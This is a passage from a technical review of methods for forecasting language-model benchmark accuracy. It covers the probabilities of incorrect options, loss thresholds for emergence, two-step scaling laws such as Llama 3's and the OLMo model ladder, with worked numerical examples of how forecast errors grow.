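Suppose carbon dioxide's probability doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the top row, oxygen's probability then grows by 64% with each tenfold increase, and in the middle row it grows by 81%. A forecaster who mistook one row for the other would be wrong about the required compute by a factor of about 100.

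Measuring the slopes that precisely would take more data than the model series provide. Suppose there are eight checkpoints, evenly spaced on a log scale over a hundredfold range of compute, and the margin scatters around its line by 0.2, an error of about 20% in the ratio of the two probabilities. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.11. If the true difference is 0.1, a forecaster could not be confident that the model would ever answer correctly, let alone predict when.

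Over the same hundredfold increase in compute, the log-likelihood of the correct option rises by 1.39. A scatter of 0.2 hardly obscures that trend, but it hides the change in the margin, which is only 0.2. This can happen even when the log-likelihoods of the correct and incorrect options both rise smoothly, if they rise at nearly the same rate. Schaeffer and colleagues write of probability that "fluctuates" on the incorrect options, but their correlation analysis covers only the log-likelihood of the correct option, so it cannot show whether the incorrect options follow compute any less regularly.

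The straight lines are a simplification, because a probability cannot exceed one. A correct option that started at a probability of 0.02 and doubled with every tenfold increase would reach that limit after 5.6 tenfold increases. With a difference in slope of 0.05, the formula puts the crossing at 8.1 tenfold increases, so the lines would have to bend before they met. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how sensitive the crossing point is to the slopes than for predicting where it will be.

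Schaeffer and colleagues make the separate claim that shifts on individual questions do not average out over a benchmark. This claim matters because few people need to know when a model will get one particular question right.

### How far the choice probability settles accuracy

When a question has K options, the correct option's choice probability leaves the result open only if it lies between 1/K and 1/2. Above 1/2, the model is certain to be right. Below 1/K, the other options must average more than 1/K because the choice probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them has a higher probability and the model is certain to be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that the choice probability contains little information about accuracy below 1/2 is therefore too broad.

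With four options, this range runs from 0.25 to 0.5. With two options, it disappears, and the choice probability fully determines accuracy. Two of the twelve benchmarks, PIQA and WinoGrande, have only two options per question. The incorrect option still affects the choice probability on these benchmarks, but converting that probability to accuracy adds no uncertainty.

Within the open range, the result depends on how the incorrect options divide their share. Let q be the choice probability of the correct option and s the part of the remaining probability that goes to the most probable incorrect option. That option has a choice probability of s × (1 − q), so the model is right when

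q > s / (1 + s)

If three incorrect options split their probability equally, s is 1/3 and the correct option needs a choice probability above 0.25. If one incorrect option has all of that probability, s is 1 and the correct option needs more than 0.5. For the first model in the photosynthesis example, oxygen has 68% of the probability on the incorrect options, so the correct option would need about 0.41, but it has 0.31. Predicting accuracy on a question therefore requires only q and s, not a separate forecast for every incorrect option.

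Whether one incorrect option usually dominates seems to depend on the benchmark. *FinExam-10K* (2026), which uses questions from professional finance exams, examined various models' wrong answers to 369 hard questions. On the median question, 92% of the wrong answers went to the same incorrect option, compared with 61% expected if the models had chosen among the incorrect options at random. On 40% of the questions, all the wrong answers were the same. Exam writers design incorrect options around plausible mistakes, which may be why different models converge on them. If a single model gave one incorrect option 92% of the probability it put on incorrect options, the correct option would need a choice probability of about 0.48 to win, close to the upper end of the open range.

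By contrast, *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles for models that process images, found that wrong answers were spread roughly evenly over the incorrect options. The models did not especially favor the option that the designers had marked as the lure. With such a spread, the correct option could be the most probable one with a choice probability not far above 1/K. Neither study measured s directly, because both recorded only which option the models picked, not how much probability the others received. Picks could also be spread evenly over many questions even if each question had one strong incorrect option. Still, a fixed rule for turning choice probability into accuracy would probably fail on at least one of the two benchmarks.

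Larger models may fall into the open range less often if they concentrate their probability on fewer options. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses a measure that falls as probability becomes more concentrated. On ARC, it was 0.376 for Llama-3 8B and 0.298 for Llama-3.1 70B, and the larger model also had the lower value on the three other benchmarks. The measure did not fall steadily with model size in the Qwen-2.5 family, where the values on ARC were 0.374 at 7 billion parameters, 0.071 at 32 billion and 0.335 at 72 billion. Greater concentration would make the final step to accuracy more reliable, but it would not help predict whether the favoured option is correct.

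The same reasoning shows why the Brier score helps so little. For a given choice probability q of the correct option, the Brier score is lowest when the incorrect options share equally and highest when one of them takes everything:

(1 − q)² × K/(K − 1) ≤ Brier score ≤ 2 × (1 − q)²

With four options and a probability q of 0.4 on the correct one, the Brier score must lie between 0.48 and 0.72. It therefore follows the choice probability fairly closely, as Schaeffer and colleagues also saw in their plots, and does not jump when an answer changes from wrong to right. But the choice probability has already lost much of its correlation with compute, and a smooth function of it cannot restore that correlation. The advice to use continuous metrics, which followed from the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, is therefore incomplete for multiple-choice tests, because a continuous metric can still depend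 on the probabilities of incorrect options, which nobody has forecast.

### Scaling laws for individual incorrect options

In the June 2024 version of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues made two suggestions. One was that developers who want a metric that changes smoothly with compute could track the vocabulary probability of the correct option on benchmarks they care about. This gives a steadier trend than accuracy and, they argue, is easier to interpret than pre-training loss. But according to the paper's argument, this probability doesn't determine whether the model will pick the correct option, so it is more useful for comparing training runs than for predicting a score.

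The more ambitious proposal is to fit a scaling law to every option of every question, including the incorrect ones, and calculate the future score from the predicted probabilities. The paper's first version says this would make it possible to predict where accuracy changes, but a later version says only that it might improve such predictions, without saying by how much. Schaeffer and colleagues are encouraged that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options rise together, but they doubt that the individual trends are regular enough to extrapolate, and they leave the attempt to future work.

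They did not test any forecasts, and they acknowledge the lack of *backtesting* (forecasting held-out results). Their correlations use the results of each whole model series, including its largest members. A trend can correlate strongly with compute and still extrapolate badly, as the sensitivity of the crossing point shows. Conversely, if the answer to a question changes from wrong to right only once as compute increases, and then stays right, the correlation may be modest even though the result is easy to forecast.

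As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to fit such laws for individual incorrect options. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a theory from educational testing to model questions individually, but it includes the incorrect options only when it calculates accuracy. Its loss and its average probability of the correct choice both leave them out. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* fits formulas to the Brier score and the error rate, which include the incorrect options, but it fits the combined score rather than each option. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) includes the backtests that the 2024 paper lacks, and one of its formulas predicts success on mathematics problems from the likelihood of a reference solution. However, the models it tests write their own answers, so there are no listed incorrect options to model.

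A researcher could test the proposal directly on a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions by fitting 4,000 curves to results from the smaller models in a series, predicting all the probabilities for the largest model, and counting how many questions it should get right. With series like those in the 2024 paper, each curve would be fitted to about a dozen points at most. Fitting the margin between the correct option and its strongest rival would need only 1,000 curves, and any trend the two options share would cancel out. But the strongest rival can change as models grow. If nitrogen overtook oxygen, for example, the margin would stop following its earlier curve.

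The researcher would then have to compare the result with a much simpler forecast that extrapolates from the correct option's likelihood, or from accuracy itself. The per-option approach uses more relevant information, but it requires estimating many more slopes, and errors in those estimates could outweigh the benefit.

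## The case for pre-training loss as the predictor

Some researchers try to predict a benchmark score from the model's pre-training loss alone, instead of fitting thousands of curves for individual answer options. They think plots of score against compute are misleading partly because compute and parameter count are poor measures of how much a model has learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue for this view in detail in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and also dispute the claim that sudden jumps in score come from the metric.

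### Many routes to the same loss

Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.53. A model with 100 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens uses the same compute but only reaches 2.77. A model with 300 million parameters would also reach 2.53 after about 150 billion tokens, using 2.3 times as much compute as the one-billion-parameter model. If loss is the right predictor, the two models at 2.53 should get about the same benchmark scores, and the one at 2.77 should do worse than both.

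Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, a Meta model that beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and under a tenth of the parameters. They attribute its better performance to more training tokens and better-filtered data.

A single measure of progress makes most sense if different models learn things in roughly the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. When a task counted as learned once a model scored 0.5 on it, the order of learning had an average rank correlation of 0.86 between pairs of models. The correlation was only 0.53 when the cut-off was half of each model's own best score, so the agreement depends a good deal on how "learned" is defined.

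### Why loss might not determine a score

Du and colleagues point out that a lower pre-training loss L need not mean a higher score, because L is an average over the whole corpus and a score depends on the loss on particular answers. Some kinds of document have higher losses than others, so L can fall without the loss changing much on the kind of text that helps with exam questions. If the corpus contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size even when L is the same.

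On multiple-choice questions, the margin also depends on the loss on the strongest incorrect option, which L does not determine either. Therefore, only experiments can show whether L predicts accuracy.

There are also theoretical reasons for caution. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They prove that if a model of a certain common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. They also show that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. These results don't establish how often either problem occurs in practice.

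An earlier paper, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), found that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, especially when the loss was close to its minimum. Du and colleagues reply that the paper studied models that were trained further on each task. They add that its theory applies only near the minimum loss, and that large language models are generally far from it.

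### Models of different sizes on one curve

To test their view, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same mix of English and Chinese text, the same tokeniser and the same architecture, which made the losses directly comparable. Three large models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained the first two on 3 trillion tokens each and the third on 2.5 trillion, and tested a checkpoint of each of these three about every 43 billion tokens.

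The other 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each completed its own learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter updates towards the end of training. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had this final phase, so it may be worse than a model that finished training on the same number of tokens.

The twelve test datasets were six in English and six Chinese counterparts. They covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematical word problems. The correlations between loss and score for the English datasets and for C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, were as follows:

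| Dataset | Kind of task | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| WinoGrande | Pronouns | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| C-Eval | Exams (Chinese) | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| MMLU | Exams | −0.804 | −0.903 |

The correlations are negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score. Strong correlations are not surprising, since loss and score both improve during training. These are more informative because each one pools the checkpoints of all three large models. If the 32-billion-parameter model had scored much higher than the 1.5-billion one at the same loss, the correlations would have been weaker. When scores are plotted against loss, the points for the three sizes lie on one curve, and the 28 smaller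 models also largely follow a common curve. When Du and colleagues plotted the three large models' scores against compute instead, the sizes separated on most tasks.

The researchers then checked two model families they had not trained. For Pythia, models of different sizes fell on the same curve on all six tasks. For LLaMA, they had to read the losses and scores off published charts. Most points agreed, but early in its training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues could not check the cause, but they suggest that LLaMA's developers may have smoothed the published curves.

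Later work has found similar patterns. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied how small models learn to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but loss seemed to be a good predictor of when the abilities appeared across sizes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve against loss on held-out text, regardless of method or model size.

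Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it in their research. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that it holds across changes in scale, architecture and tokeniser, as long as the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different corpora or tokenisers are not directly comparable. They suggest measuring all models on one public set of text and adjusting for vocabulary size. They did not test fundamentally different architectures or other optimisers.

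### The loss threshold

On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the start of training as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. MMLU and C-Eval have the weakest Spearman correlations because the order of a model's checkpoints by score is mostly noise while the scores are at that level.

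Du and colleagues think these four datasets are simply harder. RACE has a similar format to MMLU, with exam questions and worked examples in the prompt, but its answers are in a passage that the model can read. The researchers also tested three of the BIG-Bench tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported emergent abilities, and found turning points there too.

They therefore propose to define emergence by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Suppose one rescales a benchmark's score so that random guessing counts as zero. Then

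score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the *loss threshold* and f rises as L falls. Nothing in this definition requires a sudden jump at η. On MMLU, accuracy rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2.

The definition also accounts for abilities that seem to appear at a certain model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would have with that much data, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A model is past the threshold when L(N) < η, that is, when

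(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞

Raising both sides to the power 1/α and solving for N gives the size threshold:

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Smaller models score at chance, and larger ones score f(L(N)). The size threshold depends on the amount of data, because more data lowers L∞. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and a loss threshold of 2.2, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.8 billion parameters to reach that loss, while one trained on 33 billion tokens would need about 59 billion parameters. With 10 billion tokens, L∞ is 2.28, so no model would be large enough. These sizes only illustrate the formula, since the Chinchilla constants come from a different corpus and tokeniser.

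The size threshold is also very sensitive to η. With 300 billion tokens, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.1 raises the required size from 2.8 billion to 12 billion parameters. Predicting when an ability will appear therefore requires knowing η quite precisely, and so far the only way to find η with this method is to train a model whose loss falls below it. Du and colleagues accept that extrapolating from models with a higher loss cannot predict such abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes other researchers' attempts to overcome this limitation, including a test that can detect very low success rates.

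The threshold may also be less sharp than the definition suggests. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that near the point of emergence, otherwise identical training runs can split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups depending on their random starting values. The researchers tested this by resetting the upper layers of two small Qwen models and continuing their training 80 times for each mixture of data. If full training runs behave the same way, then near η, loss would predict the chance that a model has an ability, but not whether a particular model has it.

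### The threshold under continuous metrics

The 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues implies that a jump in multiple-choice accuracy should disappear under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues rescored their MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two such metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed a turning point at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not reflect any ability to answer the questions.

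To see why, imagine a model that ignores the question and always gives the same probabilities q_A, q_B, q_C and q_D to the four letters. Du and colleagues found that each letter is the correct one equally often. The model's average Brier score is then

q_A² + q_B² + q_C² + q_D² + 1/2

If the model always puts all its probability on A, the score is 1.5. If it gives each letter 0.25, the score is 0.75, the lowest possible for a model that ignores the question. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning anything about the subject. It can get below 0.75 only if its probabilities change with the question. In the experiments, models scored below 0.75 only once their loss was below the threshold.

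However, a model with a Brier score above 0.75 can still be more accurate than chance. A model that is always certain and is right 60% of the time scores 0.8, because each wrong answer scores 2. The early MMLU checkpoints were not such a case, since their accuracy was also at chance.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, where Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the published chart divides the Brier score by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model would do better than guessing.

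Du and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, who found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks when they measured the perplexity of the correct options. Du and colleagues reply, as Schaeffer and colleagues do in their 2024 paper, that this measure leaves out the incorrect options, whose perplexity can fall at the same time. Xia and colleagues had seen the perplexity of both correct and incorrect options fall until late in training. Du and colleagues still found that the overall pre-training loss predicted task performance well.

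Their reply to the metric explanation is convincing for the two exam benchmarks, but they did not rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric. A model answers GSM8K problems by writing out its reasoning, and it gets credit only if the final answer matches exactly. Small errors can compound over a long answer, so the metric may well contribute to the threshold on GSM8K.

The answer format could also contribute to the threshold on MMLU. Gu and colleagues found that one model's score with answer letters stayed at chance while its score with answer texts was already informative. Du and colleagues' argument about the four letters suggests that they used letters, so their threshold may partly mark the point at which models learn to answer with letters. The format is probably not the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, which has a similar format, rose from the start.

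### From loss to average error

Du and colleagues showed that loss and scores go together, but they did not make held-out forecasts. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), and measured every model's loss on the same held-out sample of C4. Within each collection, the average error rate over a set of tasks followed

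Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where ε is the error rate of a very bad model, and k and γ determine how fast the error falls as the loss improves. For the models trained on RedPajama, the fitted formula was

Err(L) = 0.857 − 2.21 × exp(−0.715L)

This gives an average error of 73% at a loss of 4, 60% at 3 and 49% at 2.5. The same reduction in loss lowers the error more when the loss is already low, with a reduction of 0.1 lowering it by about 0.9 percentage points near a loss of 4 and about 2.6 near 2.5.

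The formula has the same form as the exact-match formula in the 2023 paper on emergence. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer, it becomes one minus the probability of getting every token right. Gadre and colleagues instead fit all three constants to the data, which lets them use the formula for a mixture of tasks.

To make a forecast, they first predict the loss from the planned parameters and training tokens, then convert it into an error rate. The first step was cheap. Models that took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in total predicted the loss of a run 300 times as expensive to within 0.7%. For the error rate they needed a further, larger model, which brought the total to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. With it, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute. The table gives the difference between forecast and result as a percentage of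 the actual error rate:

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecasts for the average were accurate, but those for single tasks were often too inaccurate to be useful. If the true error rate on a task were 30%, a relative error of 80% would mean a forecast of either 54% or 6%. Gadre and colleagues therefore average over tasks. When they plotted the tasks separately, the error followed the exponential curve on some, changed in a step on others, and stayed close to chance on the rest. They fit a curve directly to the average, so forecasting it does not require an accurate forecast for each task.

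The figure of 0.05% is probably partly luck. The researchers fitted the three constants to only six models. When they left out the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters, the error of the RedPajama forecast rose to 10.6%. The single-task forecasts changed erratically. The error on HellaSwag for RefinedWeb fell from 82% to 7%, while the error on OpenBookQA for C4 rose from 17% to 96%. The method's ranking of models is a more modest result but may be a better guide to its usefulness. Among nine of the larger models, the predicted and actual rankings by average error had a correlation of 0.88.

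The choice of tasks also made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues included a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance on it by 10 percentage points. This excluded benchmarks such as MMLU, on which their models were close to guessing. They also predicted the average over all 46 of their tasks to within 3%, but a task on which every model guesses is easy to predict because it adds a nearly constant amount to the average. The result therefore does not show that the formula could anticipate a threshold like the one on MMLU.

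Gadre and colleagues limited their claim to models trained on the same data, and they refit the formula for each training dataset. They did not study fine-tuned models, and they left harder tasks and single-task forecasts to future work. Their loss forecasts also became unreliable for models trained on only five tokens per parameter, which is too little text for their size.

Other researchers have also found single benchmarks much noisier than loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of average accuracy, too little to rank the methods reliably. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that downstream results and loss mostly gave the same best training settings, but downstream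 results varied much more.

Loss is even less informative about individual questions. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tried to predict whether models would solve particular problems. A formula that used only training loss scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This is not very surprising, since a model's single loss value cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

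### Comparing models from different developers

Each comparison so far has been between models trained on the same data. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to extend the idea to 31 public models from many organisations, with different data, tokenisers and architectures. The title refers to the use of language models to compress text. With a suitable coding method, a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so the same text takes less space with a lower-loss model.

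To compare models with different tokenisers, they used bits per character:

BPC = −log₂ p(text) / number of characters

A model with a loss of 2 nats per token and an average of four characters per token would need about 0.72 bits to encode each character. Huang and colleagues measured bits per character on web pages, code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They compared the results with scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

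The relationship between bits per character and average score was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 within each of the three areas and −0.93 overall. Scores typically differed from the line by about three percentage points. Individual benchmarks also followed the trend fairly well, with correlations of −0.89 for MMLU and −0.95 for TriviaQA. For MMLU, the researchers scored the answer texts instead of the letters, to reduce the advantage of models trained on the multiple-choice format.

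Huang and colleagues call this a universal principle, but their own conditions are fairly restrictive:

- The text has to match the subject. Using web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general knowledge, gave a much weaker relationship.
- The results apply to base models and to fairly short inputs. Fine-tuned models no longer predict ordinary text in the same way.
- The models have to be well trained. Huang and colleagues say that the relationship may not hold for abilities that have not emerged yet, so it does not help with forecasts below the loss threshold.
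- They excluded the Qwen models from the mathematics results because these had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training. The Qwen models generally scored higher than their bits per character predicted.

A later test on code suggests that the straight line was only part of a curve. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear relationship between bits per character and score when they applied the original coding benchmarks to newer models. They then briefly trained every model on about 5,000 extra examples so that it would answer in the expected format, and tested a wider range of languages and tasks. Bits per character now had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. The score therefore follows an exponential curve, much like the one that Gadre and colleagues fitted, and over a short range such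 a curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

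## The view that accuracy can be forecast without modelling incorrect options

Gadre and colleagues could forecast an average over many tasks from pre-training loss, but their forecasts for single tasks were often far off. Most methods that other researchers have used to forecast individual benchmarks leave out the probabilities of the incorrect options. Some use a loss measured on the benchmark's correct answers, while others extrapolate accuracy itself. If these forecasts are accurate enough, developers don't need a scaling law for every option, at least when they only need the score on a whole benchmark.

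### The Llama 3 forecast

Before Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, its researchers wanted to know how well the model would do on benchmarks. *Llama 3* was to use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they describe a *two-step law*, which goes from compute to a loss on the benchmark and from that loss to accuracy:

1. They trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and found the best model size for each budget. For these best models, they fitted a straight line relating compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers on ARC-Challenge. Extending the line gave a predicted loss for the large model.
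2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. For this step they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the new small ones.

The large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the biggest of the new small runs. Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it slightly underestimated the final result, but gives no figure for the error. The second step extrapolated less far, because the largest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of the large model's compute. However, the second step relies on one curve fitting both families, even though Llama 2 had a different tokeniser and different training data.

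ARC-Challenge was probably a fairly easy benchmark to forecast. The fine-tuned version of the large model scores 96.9% on it. If the pre-trained version was nearly as good, the forecast fell on the flat top of the curve, where a sizeable error in the loss changes the accuracy very little. Meta also published this forecast for only one benchmark, which is too few to judge how often the method works.

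### The model ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a two-step law on eight benchmarks and published the error for each. The two target models were from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

They extrapolated from a "ladder" of small models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, with the same mix of data as the targets. The 16 runs took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

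All the main forecasts are for the cloze format, in which the model scores the text of each answer. The *task loss* is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, averaged over the benchmark's questions. The first step is to predict this loss using the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for pre-training loss, with constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

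The second step converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

b is the accuracy at very low loss, and a is negative, so accuracy falls from b towards a + b as the loss rises. The curve is steepest at L₀, and k sets how steep it is. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the first formula to the 16 finished runs, averaging the last five checkpoints of each to reduce noise. To fit the second, they could also use checkpoints from the middle of training, about 1,400 in all. They added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to stop this fit from failing on noisy benchmarks.

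For MMLU, the two fitted formulas were

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

Acc(L) = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At very high loss, the second formula gives an accuracy of 26%, close to the chance level of 25%. For the 7-billion-parameter target, the first formula gives a task loss of 0.75, which the second converts to an accuracy of about 51%. The real score was about 49%. The published forecast was within 0.6 points of it, and the difference between the two forecasts probably comes from rounding the exponents to two decimal places. Even with unlimited parameters and text, the formulas give a task loss of 0.45 and an accuracy of about 77%, so a developer should be wary of using them for much stronger models.

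The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points of accuracy. The forecasts in the last four columns replace the task loss with other quantities, which the sections below explain.

| Benchmark | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | With incorrect options, 7B | With incorrect options, 13B | C4 loss, 7B | C4 loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
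| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average of the rows | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

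Forecasts based on task loss were accurate enough for many planning decisions on the first four benchmarks, where they were within about two points of the real score, but not on the two ARC benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so chance variation is about 1.4 points, which cannot explain an error of more than 10 points.

The same ladder also had some success with a much larger target, a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, which took nearly 600 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. The forecasts were within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but errors were higher overall. Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

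Bhagia and colleagues could not use the same method to forecast scores when models answer with a letter, because the small models mostly score near chance in that format. They instead fitted the second step to early checkpoints of the target models, taken after accuracy had stopped rising rapidly from chance. The resulting MMLU forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but they required about half of the smaller target model's training and a quarter of the larger one's.

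### How a small error in task loss grows

Suppose a developer has fitted these two formulas to small models on a four-option benchmark. The numbers are invented:

L(N, D) = 0.60 + 120/N^0.3 + 80/D^0.25

Acc(L) = 1 − 0.75 / (1 + exp(−12(L − 0.80)))

The planned model has 10 billion parameters and will train on a trillion tokens. Both N^0.3 and D^0.25 are then 1,000, so the predicted task loss is 0.60 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.80. This is the midpoint of the sigmoid, so the predicted accuracy is 1 − 0.75/2, or 62.5%.

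After training, the real loss turns out to be 0.84, which is 5% higher than predicted. Even if the second formula is exactly right, the real accuracy is 53.7%, and the forecast was 8.8 points too high. The same 5% error matters less elsewhere on the curve:

| Predicted loss | Real loss | Predicted accuracy | Real accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.155 | 27.0% | 26.0% | 1.0 |
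| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 35.6% | 31.4% | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 62.5% | 53.7% | 8.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.6825 | 89.4% | 85.3% | 4.1 |

At the midpoint of the fitted curve, an error in the predicted loss changes the accuracy forecast by |a| × k/4 times that error. HellaSwag's curve is steep (k = 12.74), so an error of 0.01 in task loss can shift the forecast by up to 2.3 points. The forecast worked there because the predicted losses were within 0.3% and 1.2% of the real ones. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss for the 7-billion-parameter target was off by 11.7%, but the accuracy forecast missed by only 3.1 points because the curve is shallow (k = 2.21).

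On ARC-Challenge, errors in both steps lowered the accuracy forecast for the same target. The predicted loss was 7.0% too high, and the sigmoid underestimated accuracy by 7.6% even when Bhagia and colleagues gave it the real loss. The combined forecast was 16.9% too low.

Fluctuation in task loss might help identify in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured this fluctuation over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder run. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main study for being noisy, it correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. However, the result depends heavily on WinoGrande, one of the two noisy benchmarks, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

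### Adding the incorrect options, and other variations

Bhagia and colleagues knew of the argument that incorrect options make accuracy hard to predict, and they tested a version of the ladder that includes them. They replaced the task loss with a quantity called TaskCE, short for task cross-entropy. For one question it is

TaskCE = L_correct + log(exp(−L_1) + exp(−L_2) + … + exp(−L_K))

where L_1 to L_K are the losses on the K options. If these were the full negative log-likelihoods, TaskCE would be the negative logarithm of the correct option's choice probability.

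The second step improved slightly, with an average error of 2.75% against 3.6% for task loss when both started from the real values. One would expect this if the incorrect options carry information about accuracy. But the complete forecasts were worse on average, and much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, because small errors in the first step had large effects. On PIQA, a TaskCE of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the 13-billion-parameter target, an error of 0.6% in TaskCE led to an error of 2.9% in accuracy.

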